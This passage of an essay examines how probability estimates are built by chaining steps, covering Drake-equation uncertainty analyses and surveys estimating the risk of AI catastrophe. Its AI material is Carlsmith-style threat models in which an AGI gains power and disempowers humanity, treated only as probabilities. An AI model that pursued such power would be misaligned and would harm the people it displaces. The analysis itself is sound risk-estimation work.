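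These results don't contradict Yudkowsky, because they concern a different task. Bar-Hillel's subjects judged a whole chain at a glance, without multiplying. They also knew the probability of each draw, which did not depend on the other draws, so they could not forget to condition on earlier steps or avoid a value near 1. Someone who judges a detailed story about an AI takeover as a whole is in much the same position as the forecasters, and will probably overestimate its probability. Dividing the story into steps avoids that error but can lead to the one Yudkowsky describes.

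*Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a blog post replying to Yudkowsky, defends dividing an event into steps for this reason. Yudkowsky had criticized the blogger's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive people frozen after death. The blogger argued that going through the stages protects against the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go smoothly. He also denied being a sceptic looking for extra stages, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. Setting the threshold first was a sensible precaution against bias in choosing the stages. It would not have helped with conditioning, since a person can hope for a high answer and still give the later stages probabilities that are too low.

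### What people leave off the list

An experiment on cars that won't start gives evidence that people make Yudkowsky's third error, ignoring alternative routes. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people what share of failures each possible cause in a diagram would account for. Some people saw the full diagram, which had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Others saw versions without three of the named branches.

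The missing causes should have moved into "all other problems". The table shows how much of them did.

| Diagram | Share that "all other problems" should have had | Share that people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Full | – | 7.8% |
| Without the starting system, ignition and vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Without the battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

The expected shares assume that the others would have answered much as the people who saw the full diagram did. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. When a cause was not listed, people mostly left it out of their estimates, even though the diagram had a place for unlisted causes.

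Carlsmith made a similar allowance when he added a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that his six steps miss. The experiment suggests that such allowances tend to be too small. His partial answer is that almost any story of an AI takeover includes his last three steps, and he doubted that missing routes could account for more than half of the risk. If they accounted for half, his estimate would rise from 5 per cent to 10.

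But forgetting possibilities can also make the estimate for a step too high. A step fails if anything stops it, and an estimator who has thought of two ways to stop a rogue AI system will assign too little probability to the ways they haven't thought of. Whether the final answer is too low or too high depends on whether the estimator has forgotten more ways for the catastrophe to happen or more ways to prevent it.

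### Splitting into alternatives

Naming more possibilities has the opposite effect. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students about the causes of death in the United States. One group put the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58 per cent on average. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added to 73 per cent. Naming specific causes reminded people of cases that the general phrase did not.

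Splitting an event into alternatives therefore tends to raise its estimated probability, while splitting it into requirements tends to lower it. An estimator working on Carlsmith's fifth step can split it into alternatives without noticing. His report describes eleven factors that could help an AI system gain power, including hacking, money, hired human labour and political influence. He included them partly to show how many obstacles such a system would face, but a reader who considers them one at a time may well raise their estimate. A list of eleven ways to stop the system, such as product recalls, bans and shutting down data centres, would probably lower it again. Before settling on a value, an estimator should list what could help the system and what could stop it in about equal detail.

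### Whether splitting improves estimates

The experiments so far show how estimates change, but not whether they become more accurate. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested accuracy on quantities with known answers. They had 280 people make 1,078 estimates for ten problems, either directly or by estimating several parts and multiplying them. Splitting the problem helped when the answer was an extreme number that people knew little about, but often made estimates worse on other problems. In an earlier reanalysis of previous studies, they had similarly found that splitting improved accuracy on nine extreme and uncertain problems but not on six others.

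The number of civilizations in the galaxy is about as extreme and uncertain as a quantity can be, so these results give some support to Drake's method, but less to Carlsmith's. People misjudge very large numbers partly because they have no feel for the difference between a million and a billion, and the parts are easier to picture. Carlsmith's estimate is a probability, so it can't exceed 100 per cent, and its parts are not obviously easier to judge than the whole. People in the experiments could also estimate each part separately, without imagining six changes to the world in a row.

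Evidence from AI forecasters is only indirect. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) tested how 38 prompts affected the forecasts of four language models. Most made almost no difference. Prompts to consider base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened, helped slightly. Prompts to use Bayesian reasoning, which means starting with a probability and revising it for each piece of evidence, made the forecasts clearly worse. This suggests that following a correct formal procedure does not guarantee a better forecast. But the study did not test long chains of conditional probabilities, and the models were from 2024.

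### When to expect each error

The direction of the error depends on how the estimator arrived at the number.

| What the estimator does | Likely error in the result |
|---|---|
| Judges a long or detailed story as a whole | Too high |
| Takes each value from today's world, when the steps share a cause | Too low |
| Gives middling values to steps that are nearly certain | Too low |
| Gives middling values to steps that are nearly impossible | Too high |
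| Leaves out other routes to the outcome | Too low |
| Forgets ways in which a step could fail | Too high |

The fourth row is easy to overlook because Yudkowsky discusses only the third. Someone who gave 10 per cent to each part of Carlsmith's story about the lottery, the lightning and the shark would get one in a thousand, which is far too high. Middling values make estimates too low for likely outcomes and too high for unlikely ones, so their use alone doesn't show that an estimate of AI risk is too low. A critic has to argue, as Soares did, that the true values are close to 1.

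One estimate can contain several of these errors, and they may not cancel. An estimator can check for them by writing down a direct estimate of the final result before choosing values for the steps. If the product of the steps is very different from the direct estimate, at least one of the two is wrong, and rechecking the steps may show which.

Another check is to start in the middle of the chain, as the prediction markets in effect did for Silver. Multiplying only the last two of Carlsmith's values gives 38 per cent, his probability of an existential catastrophe in a world where power-seeking AI has just done a trillion dollars of damage. Soares's values give 95 per cent for the same world, and the superforecasters' medians give 2 per cent. Anyone who would think catastrophe much more likely after such news than their own last two values imply has probably not conditioned those values enough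 on the earlier steps, and should raise them before multiplying.

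## The 2018 analysis that replaced single values with distributions

A single value for a factor, however carefully chosen, leaves out the estimator's uncertainty. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replaced each single value in the Drake equation with a probability distribution to see how including this uncertainty changed the result. The equation still gave many civilizations on average, but it also gave a substantial probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

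### Nine factors between 0 and 0.2

They began with an invented case. Nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilization arises around a given star. All anyone knows about each factor is that it lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value in that range equally likely. The natural single value is the midpoint, 0.1. Nine factors of 0.1 multiply to one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilizations. The chance that it has none is

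(1 − 10⁻⁹) to the power 10¹¹ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴,

which is zero for any practical purpose. Someone who trusted this calculation and then saw an empty galaxy would have to conclude that something very strange was going on.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord then kept the whole range of each factor and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. They drew a value for each factor at random from its distribution, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times to see the spread of results. The chance of an empty galaxy rose to 21.45 per cent.

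The expected number of civilizations is 100 in both calculations, because each factor still averages 0.1 and the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages. Individual draws can give as many as 51,200 civilizations, but half give fewer than about 9, and a quarter give fewer than one. Only about 18 per cent give more than 100, and those are large enough to raise the average to 100.

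### Why the chance of an empty galaxy rises

Each draw gives a value of N, the number of civilizations to expect if those nine values were the true ones. The actual number would still vary by chance, and with so many stars, the probability that it is zero is e⁻ᴺ, where e is about 2.718.

| N in one draw | Chance of an empty galaxy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 9 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
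| 0.01 | 99% |

The overall chance of emptiness is the average of e⁻ᴺ across all the draws. The single-value calculation instead computes e⁻ᴺ once, using the average N of 100, which gives a different answer.

*SSC Journal Club*, a favorable Slate Star Codex blog post about the paper, makes the same point with a coin toss. In its example, God tosses a coin and makes ten billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but anyone who found an empty sky would conclude that the coin had landed tails and would not need a theory about aliens in hiding.

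Very large values of N can't offset small ones. A draw with N = 10,000 adds a hundred times as much to the average of N as a draw with N = 100, but both add practically nothing to the chance of emptiness, which comes almost entirely from draws where N is below about 3. By Jensen's inequality, the average of e⁻ᴺ is never lower than e⁻ᴺ at the average N, because the curve of e⁻ᴺ bends upwards. The gap grows as N becomes more uncertain.

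### Resampling the published values

The invented case shows that ignoring uncertainty can produce a false paradox, but not that astronomers had made this mistake. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord therefore collected published values for Drake's factors. The values of N in this literature spanned 11 orders of magnitude.

They combined the values by resampling. They picked one published value at random for each of the seven factors and multiplied the seven together, so a single estimate might take its fl from one author and its L from another. Repeating this many times gave a mean N of 53 million, a median of 100, and a 30 per cent chance that N was below 1. They used N below 1 as a rough marker for being alone in the galaxy. This slightly overstates the chance of being alone. In the invented case, N is below 1 in 25 per cent of draws, but the galaxy is empty in 21 per cent.

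There are good reasons to distrust resampling, which treats disagreement between authors as a measure of uncertainty. Authors copy one another's values, so a number that appears ten times may rest on one person's guess. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord thought the collection leaned towards high values, because people who doubt that aliens exist seldom publish estimates. Resampling also picks each factor's value separately at random, although an author who is pessimistic about the origin of life may be pessimistic about intelligence too.

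A critic looked up seven of the lowest values for fl and fi in the collection, was able to check six, and found that the paper had reported four incorrectly. One value listed for fi, one in 100,000, came from Carl Sagan's 1963 paper, where it was his figure for the share of all stars with a communicating civilization. His value for fi was one-tenth. Errors like this make the 30 per cent figure doubtful, but the analysis still shows that someone who took the published disagreement seriously was not justified in being sure that the galaxy has many civilizations.

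### The authors' own distributions

For their main analysis, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord chose a distribution for each factor after reviewing what scientists know about it. Six of the seven are log-uniform, meaning every order of magnitude within the limits is equally likely. If fi is log-uniform between 0.001 and 1, it is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.1 and 1.

| Factor | Distribution | Values |
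|---|---|---|
| R∗, stars formed each year | Log-uniform | 1 to 100 |
| fp, fraction with planets | Log-uniform | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne, habitable planets per system | Log-uniform | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl, fraction on which life begins | Calculated from a log-normal rate | Rate centred on 1 per planet, standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude |
| fi, fraction with intelligence | Log-uniform | 0.001 to 1 |
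| fc, fraction detectable | Log-uniform | 0.01 to 1 |
| L, years detectable | Log-uniform | 100 to 10,000,000,000 |

The mean of N is 27 million and the median is 0.32. As in Drake's lecture exercise, a few huge values account for the gap. There is a 52 per cent chance that N is below 1, and a 38 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the whole observable universe. Taking the Fermi observation into account raises both probabilities.

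Researchers had used distributions before 2018, though for somewhat different purposes. Duncan Forgan simulated whole galaxies star by star, with random values for the properties of stars, planets and life. Nicolas Glade and colleagues treated the appearance of civilizations as a random process in time. In 2010 Claudio Maccone replaced Drake's factors with random variables. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, explain his result that the product of enough independent factors follows a log-normal distribution, whatever the distributions of the individual factors. A log-normal distribution is a bell curve on a scale of orders of magnitude.

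Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, mentioned Maccone and Glade but judged assigning values to the factors "rather meaningless" until someone has a good theory of life, intelligence and technology. Prantzos also pointed out that the product of fl, fi and fc cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord started from similar uncertainty about factors such as fl, but concluded that a distribution wide enough to express it can still show whether an empty galaxy should be surprising. Their contribution was to use distributions that wide and to calculate the probability that N is tiny, whereas most earlier writers had estimated a typical N.

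### A rate for the origin of life

The treatment of fl matters more than all the other choices together. A fraction cannot be greater than 1, but the number of times life would be expected to begin on a planet can be. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord therefore put their uncertainty on this expected number, r. It is the product of the rate at which life begins in a given volume, the volume available on the planet, and the time available. The chance that life begins at least once is then

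fl = 1 − e⁻ʳ.

If r is one in a million, fl is also about one in a million. If r is 1, fl is 63 per cent, and if r is 10, life is practically certain to begin.

They gave r a log-normal distribution with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so r has roughly a two-thirds chance of lying between 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10⁵⁰. The upper figure is absurd if taken literally, since the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. But only the spread below 1 affects the answer, because fl is practically 1 for any value of r far above 1.

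With a range this wide, r is almost never close to 1. In about 48 per cent of draws, life begins on fewer than one in a hundred suitable planets, usually far fewer, and in just under half it begins on more than 99 in a hundred. The remaining 2 per cent or so fall in between.

The argument for such a range is that the origin of life may have required an improbable arrangement of molecules, and the probability of an arrangement falls exponentially with its size. Suppose life began when one particular chain of RNA formed by chance. RNA has four kinds of unit, so the odds against forming a given chain are about 10²⁴ to one for 40 units and 10⁹⁰ to one for 150. Nobody knows how short a chain could copy itself, or how many different chains could do so. An uncertainty of a hundred or so units in length therefore makes the rate uncertain by more than 60 orders of magnitude.

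The supplement to "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" compares the origin of life with protein folding, in which a long molecule has to find one working shape among an immense number, and describes an even larger uncertainty as conservative. It also considers what might happen after life began. According to Slate Star Codex's summary, a planet's first genetic system might copy itself too inaccurately for complex life, or so accurately that evolution almost stops. If early improvements prevented better systems from evolving, life could remain at that stage for longer than the universe has existed.

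Useful molecules could be far more common than the odds for a single chain suggest, because molecules don't assemble purely at random. Surfaces, cycles of wetting and drying, or unknown catalysts could favor them. This possibility justifies giving high rates substantial probability, and the model gives them half. But it doesn't rule out low rates, because nobody has yet shown a path from simple chemistry to a living cell.

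### Whether one wide range produces the result

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord tested how much the conclusion depended on the other six factors by setting them all to their most optimistic values. These multiply to 10¹², so N is below 1 only if fl is less than one in a trillion. It was still that low in 41 per cent of cases. The assumed values are generous, since if fl were 1 they would give 10¹² civilizations, more than the number of stars in the galaxy. Kipping and Lewis consider it a flaw that Drake's equation allows such a result, because it has no term for limited space.

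The check shows that uncertainty about fl is enough by itself to produce the result, but not whether the result would hold without that uncertainty. Lumina, a company that makes software for modelling decisions, rebuilt the analysis and tested this. With fl fixed at 100 per cent, there was still a 10 per cent chance that N was below 1. The chance was 17 per cent with fl fixed at 16 per cent, and 23 per cent with a mild distribution that gave fl an average of about 9 per cent.

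Lumina's rebuild of the full model gave 48 per cent instead of the published 52, and the company could not find the reason. The cause is probably a difference in units. Lumina reports that the middle half of its values for r ran from 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁴, which implies a standard deviation of about 22 orders of magnitude. That equals a standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, which count factors of 2.718 rather than factors of ten. With a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, the same calculation gives 52 per cent.

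In this accidental test, cutting the width by more than half barely changed the answer for the galaxy. The next table takes the test further. Its first row gives the published results, and the other rows keep the remaining six distributions the same and assume about 100 billion galaxies.

| Standard deviation of r, in orders of magnitude | Chance that N is below 1 in the Milky Way | Chance of being alone in the observable universe |
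|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52% | 38% |
| 22 | 48% | 25% |
| 10 | 41% | 8% |
| 5 | 31% | 0.5% |

The result for the observable universe depends almost completely on the extreme range of fl, while the result for the Milky Way hardly depends on it. Billions of galaxies would all be empty only if fl were extraordinarily small, and only a very wide distribution gives such values much weight.

The result also depends on the centre of the distribution. A median of 1 for r splits the probability equally between planets where life is expected and planets where it isn't, and the 52 per cent largely reflects this split. Moving the median up by 20 orders of magnitude lowers the figure to about 38 per cent, and moving it down by the same amount raises it to about 66. Lumina also found signs in the paper of a second version, in which rate, volume and time each have a log-uniform distribution. In that version,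 life almost never begins in 84 per cent of draws, and the chance that N is below 1 is also 84 per cent. Lumina could not tell from the text which version produced which results, though the published 52 per cent fits the log-normal one.

The critic who looked up the published values objected that fl had received special treatment. When he gave fl, like the other factors, a log-uniform range based on the literature, the chance of being alone in the observable universe fell to 0.004 per cent, and he concluded that the effect had vanished. But in the same calculation, the chance that N was below 1 in the Milky Way was practically unchanged at 50 per cent, so his objection holds only for the claim about the observable universe.

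He preferred a range for fl of 0.01 to 1, and after also counting habitable moons and adjusting the other factors, he got a 6 per cent chance for the galaxy. The lower limit of 0.01 relies on work by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis, who inferred from life's early start on Earth that life arises on at least 13 per cent of similar planets, with 95 per cent confidence. They began by treating every value of the probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. That assumption gives all values below 0.001 a combined chance of only 0.1 per cent before any evidence is considered, so it is less neutral than it looks.

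He also complained that the method is biased, because a fraction has a ceiling of 1 but no floor, so any new uncertainty can only lower the result. This is a fair criticism of the log-uniform factors. For example, lowering the bottom of the range for fi from 0.001 to 0.00001 also lowers its median by a factor of ten. The criticism is less fair to the treatment of fl, because widening the distribution of r stretches it equally in both directions and leaves its median unchanged.

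### All or nothing

Kipping and Lewis reached a similar picture of life in the universe from a different starting point. They borrowed a thought experiment from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who imagined testing whether an unknown chemical dissolves in many beakers of water. It will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none. It would dissolve in about half only if the small temperature differences between beakers happened to fall in the narrow range where they change the outcome. On this view, life should begin on almost every Earth-like planet or on hardly any.

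They then gave the intuition a mathematical form. They reduced Drake's equation to the rate at which civilizations appear at available sites, divided by the rate at which existing ones disappear. If this ratio is x, the fraction of sites that are occupied in a steady state is

F = x/(1 + x).

F rises from 9 to 91 per cent as x goes from 0.1 to 10. Outside those two orders of magnitude, F is close to 0 or 1. If x could lie anywhere between 10⁻³⁰ and 10³⁰, with every order of magnitude equally likely, F would have only a one in thirty chance of being between 9 and 91 per cent. The distribution of F would then be proportional to 1/(F(1 − F)), a curve with a peak at each end that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932.

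A galaxy crowded with technology does not fit what astronomers see, so Kipping and Lewis think hopeful searchers have to rely on x falling in the narrow middle range. Larger surveys don't help much if x is tiny. If x is 10⁻³⁰, extending a search from ten thousand stars to all hundred billion in the galaxy makes success ten million times more likely, but the chance is still only 10⁻¹⁹.

This supports the shape that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord gave to fl, with almost all the probability at the two ends, but not any particular split between them. Kipping and Lewis admit that x has no sensible lower limit, and with a log-uniform distribution the result depends on that limit. If a fraction is log-uniform between 10⁻²² and 1, it has an even chance of being below 10⁻¹¹. If the range starts at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, that chance is 89 per cent. No measurement supports either of these limits over the other.

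Distributions meant to express ignorance can give very different answers. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki 2016) used one that spreads probability even more widely over tiny values than the 2018 paper did, and got an 18 per cent chance that aliens exist anywhere in the observable universe. Other assumptions within the same approach gave between 1.4 and 47 per cent. The chance that we are alone was therefore between 53 and 98.6 per cent, compared with 38 per cent in the 2018 paper.

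### Factors that rise and fall together

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord drew each factor independently. Verendel and Häggström had shown in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) that this choice can reverse a conclusion. They considered the probabilities that a suitable planet develops simple life, that simple life leads to a civilization like humanity's, and that such a civilization becomes visible across the universe. They asked what finding microbes on another planet would imply for the last probability, and so for humanity's future.

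If the three probabilities are independent, the discovery is bad news, because it raises the first probability, and the others must then be lower to explain why nobody sees any great civilizations. Verendel and Häggström found this with both uniform distributions, in which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and log-uniform ones. They preferred the log-uniform distributions because the chance assembly of a long RNA molecule could easily have a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰, and a uniform distribution gives that possibility a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰.

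They then made the three probabilities equal, on the idea that a universe may be generally favorable or generally unfavorable to complexity. Under this assumption, finding microbes was good news because it suggested a favorable universe. They thought perfect correlation was unrealistically extreme, but the exercise showed that the conclusion depended on an assumption few people state.

If all nine factors in the invented case always take the same value, high values occur together and so do low ones. This raises both the average number of civilizations, from 100 to 5,120, and the chance of an empty galaxy, from 21 to 28 per cent.

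The effect on the full 2018 model is smaller because the range for fl is much wider than the others. If the other six factors rose and fell together while fl stayed independent, the chance that N is below 1 would rise from 52 per cent to about 61 per cent. If fl moved with them too, the chance would be about 48 per cent. The assumption of independence therefore has little effect on this probability, though it can greatly affect what people infer from new evidence about one factor.

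### What newer work implies about fl

The best evidence on the origin of life is that life began early on Earth. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, tried to calculate how strong this evidence is. Earth had oceans about 4.4 billion years ago, and a recent genetic study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, which leaves about 0.2 billion years for life to begin. Kipping takes the total lifespan of Earth's biosphere to be 5.3 billion years.

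If life begins very rarely, it could have begun at any point in that lifespan, and the chance that it did so in the first 0.2 billion years is about one in 26. But people can ask the question only on a planet where life began early enough for intelligence to follow. If intelligence usually takes billions of years, this requirement roughly doubles the chance of an early start even when the origin of life is rare. The odds in favour of rapid origins are then at least

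5.304 ÷ (2 × 0.204) ≈ 13 to 1.

Older evidence had given lower odds, 3.8 to 1 from fossils 3.7 billion years old and 8.7 to 1 from carbon in a crystal 4.1 billion years old. Kipping cautions that the new result depends on the date of the common ancestor, which further study may overturn, and that planets with conditions like Earth's may be rare.

His calculation compares a very fast rate with a very slow one, which suits the 2018 distribution because nearly all of its draws are one or the other. It would turn even odds into 13 to 1 in favour of the fast rate. In the 2018 model, that would reduce the chance that N is below 1 in the Milky Way from 52 to about 16 per cent, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 38 to about 5 per cent. No plausible adjustment to the other six factors would change the results nearly as much, and this change comes from a single date. The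 results also depend on the prior odds. Someone who began with the version in which 84 per cent of draws have life almost never starting would still put the probability of a slow origin at nearly 30 per cent.

Researchers disagree about whether the existence of life on Earth counts as evidence too. Verendel and Häggström leave it out, because observers can only find themselves on a planet where life began. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) argues that it should count, and that the right comparison is with the young Earth before life appeared, when it was an ordinary Earth-like planet. With equal prior odds, the paper puts the probability that life usually arises quickly on such planets above 91 per cent. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) suggests that some of the dispute over life's early start arises because formulas that look incompatible can differ only in which facts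 they treat as known beforehand and which as new data. Even then, anyone making an estimate still has to decide how probable each rate was before counting any of those facts.

In *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, Endres (2025) approached fl through chemistry, comparing the information needed to describe a simple cell with the rate at which a chemical soup could supply it. The largest part of the description, based on a computer model of a bacterium, is roughly a billion bits, which would require an average of about two bits a year over 500 million years. The soup's molecules hold perhaps ten million bits and last about a day each, so they could supply around 100 bits a second if none were wasted.

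On those figures, the soup would need to keep only about one bit in a billion. Endres still calls the barriers to a first cell formidable, because most encounters between molecules produce nothing useful, and nobody knows what fraction do. He says every quantity in the comparison except the time available is highly uncertain. His estimate therefore supports a wide distribution more than it supports a low value, and it does little to offset Kipping's odds.

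### Whether the paradox is dissolved

A commenter on Lumina's article thought the word "dissolving" claimed too much. Some astronomers have argued for a crowded galaxy and others for an empty one. The commenter argued that anyone could give each view a 50 per cent chance, announce a 50 per cent chance that humanity is alone, and claim to have solved the problem without determining which view is right.

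The commenter is right that the 52 per cent figure contains little information, since most of it comes from an even division between a high fl and a low one. But the paradox depends on a confident expectation that civilizations are common. A 50 per cent chance of an empty galaxy removes that confidence, and so would the 10 per cent chance that remains even if life begins on every suitable planet. To restore the paradox, someone would have to show that none of the factors can be very small, and nobody has done that for fl, fi or L.

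The answer is weaker for a more demanding version of the paradox. If advanced civilizations could travel between galaxies, or build things large enough to see from other galaxies, then we have to explain why we see no sign of them in billions of galaxies. Someone who gives fl a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude can still find an empty Milky Way unsurprising, but would put the chance of an otherwise empty universe at about one in two hundred.

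## What uncertainty does to a probability of AI catastrophe

Replacing single values with ranges in the Drake equation made an empty galaxy unsurprising. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, a health economist who also published the essay as Froolow, argued that the same change makes an AI catastrophe much less likely than most people who worry about it believe. Bates surveyed people about a list of steps to catastrophe adapted from Joseph Carlsmith's, then resampled their answers, as Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had resampled published values for Drake's factors. Bates reported a risk of about 1.6 per cent.

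He wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that put the risk at 15 per cent if AGI is invented. The fund counted a move below 7 per cent or above 35 per cent as a major change of mind, so a move to 1.6 per cent would have been dramatic. Open Philanthropy later gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its own contest, though its judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

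### Forty-two respondents and 5,000 runs

Carlsmith's numbers did not fit the Future Fund's question. His estimate of the risk by 2070 allowed for the chance that nobody would have built the necessary AI by then. The fund assumed that AGI had arrived and asked only about systems that escape human control. Bates therefore dropped Carlsmith's first step and added one in which nobody deliberately gives an AGI a catastrophic task. He recruited respondents through Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, three websites whose readers often discuss AI risk. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

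| Step, given AGI and the earlier steps | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI systems | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives an AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| An AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
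| The AGI's power grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Average when asked directly for the total | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The experts differed most from the whole group on the fifth step, whether people could contain a misbehaving AI. Replacing the whole group's figure for that step with the experts' 75.9 per cent raises the group's total from 18.7 to 24.9 per cent. This closes a little over half of the gap to the experts' total of 29.6 per cent, though Bates thought the step explained almost all of it.

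Bates acknowledged that respondents understood "aligned" in different ways and that they could not give a range instead of a single number, although some wanted to. He also changed answers of 0 and 100 per cent to 1 and 99, because he needed to convert the answers to odds and certainty has no finite odds. As a result, an answer of 99.9 per cent counted as more certain than an answer of 100.

A spreadsheet mixed different people's answers in each of 5,000 runs, and the 1.6 per cent is an average of the 5,000 products.

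Bates preferred to emphasize that more than half of the runs gave a risk below 3 per cent. His text puts about 38 per cent of runs in the lowest band and another 13 per cent between that band and 3 per cent, for a total of 51 per cent. Commenters on the essay quoted different figures from its chart, with 33.2 per cent of runs below 1 per cent and 13 per cent between 3 and 7 per cent. These bands don't match those in the text, so the evidence supports nothing more exact than "about half". Around 5 per cent of runs gave a risk of 50 per cent or more, and 7.6 per cent gave one above 35 per cent.

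### The case for looking at the spread

Bates's argument starts from the fact that a very low probability at one step keeps the product low, whatever the other steps are. If four steps each get 60 per cent and a fifth gets 10, the product is about 1.3 per cent, and a sixth step at 100 per cent can't raise it. If people disagree widely about each step, many runs will include at least one very low answer.

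He also tested whether the method produced low risks automatically. When he varied each of Carlsmith's values by no more than 1 per cent, the runs stayed close to Carlsmith's own result, so the low results come from wide disagreement. He still found 35 to 40 per cent of runs below 3 per cent when he used only the experts' answers, or an adjusted set of answers from Carlsmith and his reviewers. Merging the six steps into four removed the most extreme low results but kept the general pattern.

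Bates's best argument is about policy. If the danger is high, it may be worth giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI to avoid it. If the danger is low, governments could treat it like natural pandemics, relying mostly on voluntary precautions and committing huge resources if something goes wrong. A policy designed for a middling risk might suit neither situation. He therefore recommended spending much more on finding out which situation we are in, and thought studying the containment step would reveal the most.

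He still thought the risk was worth worrying about. If donating bone marrow to a stranger carried a 1.6 per cent risk of death, he wrote, he would think very hard before agreeing. He also expected most measures that were cost-effective before his essay to remain so, because so many cheap precautions were still available.

### Why the average stays put

The essay's commenters raised the main objection to the 1.6 per cent. It begins with what it means to be uncertain about a probability. In one of their examples, you win a game if two coins both land heads. The first is fair. The second lands heads either 2 per cent or 98 per cent of the time, and you don't know which. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1 per cent or 49 per cent.

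If both possibilities are equally likely, you would expect 400 games to include 200 with each kind of second coin. You would expect to win 2 of the 200 games with one kind (1 per cent) and 98 of the 200 with the other (49 per cent). That is 100 wins in 400 games, or 25 per cent, the arithmetic mean of 1 and 49. Someone deciding whether to bet on one game needs only the 25 per cent, unless they can inspect the coin first.

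The same rule applies to a chain of steps. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 20 or 80 per cent, which gives each a mean of 50 per cent. If the two uncertainties are independent, the four combinations of these values are equally likely.

| First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 20% | 80% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% |
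| 80% | 80% | 64% |

Three of the four products are below 25 per cent, which is the pattern Bates found in his runs. But the mean of the four is

(4 + 16 + 16 + 64) ÷ 4 = 25 per cent,

exactly what multiplying 50 per cent by 50 per cent gives. For independent factors, the mean of the product always equals the product of the means. Widening the ranges around the same means makes low products more common and high ones higher, and the two effects cancel.

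Bates's survey confirms this. The arithmetic mean of his 5,000 runs was 9.65 per cent. At a commenter's request, he also multiplied the arithmetic means of the answers to each of the six steps, without simulation, and got 9.74 per cent. He attributed the small difference to questions some people had left blank.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord could raise the chance of an empty galaxy without changing the average of N, because that chance depends mostly on how often N is tiny. In Carlsmith's model, by contrast, the product is already the probability of a catastrophe, so its average is the overall chance of one. A distribution can show that the risk is probably below 3 per cent, just as it can show that N is probably small, but the chance that the risk is below 3 per cent is different from the chance of a catastrophe.

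### Where the 1.6 per cent comes from

Bates averaged the runs by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9 and 1 per cent is odds of 1 to 99. The geometric mean of 9 and 99 is about 30, so this method averages the two probabilities to odds of about 1 to 30, or 3.2 per cent. Their arithmetic mean is 5.5 per cent.

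In the coin game, the geometric mean of the odds for 1 and 49 per cent corresponds to a probability of 9 per cent. Suppose someone offers to pay you $80 if you win and asks for $20 if you lose. The correct chance of winning is 25 per cent, so you would gain $5 on average. If you believed the chance was 9 per cent, you would expect to lose about $11 and would turn the bet down.

The next table shows how much the choice of average affects the survey's results.

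| Calculation from the survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Arithmetic mean of the 5,000 mixed runs | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 mixed runs | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic mean of each person's own product | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds of each person's own product | 2.3% |
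| Geometric mean of odds of the totals people gave directly | 23.2% |

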